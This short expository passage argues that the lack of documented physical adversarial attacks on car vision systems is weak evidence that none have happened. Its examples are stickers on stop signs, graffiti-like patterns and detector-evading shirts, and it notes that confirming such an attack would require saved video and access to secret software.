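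The lack of a documented attack is weak evidence that none has happened. A car that misses a stop sign because of a sticker would look much like one that misses it because of glare, and a pattern designed to pass as graffiti may be recorded as vandalism. A person whose shirt hides them from a detector sets off no alarm for anyone to investigate. To confirm an attack, someone would have to keep the video, suspect the pattern and test it on the same software, which is usually secret in commercial cars.
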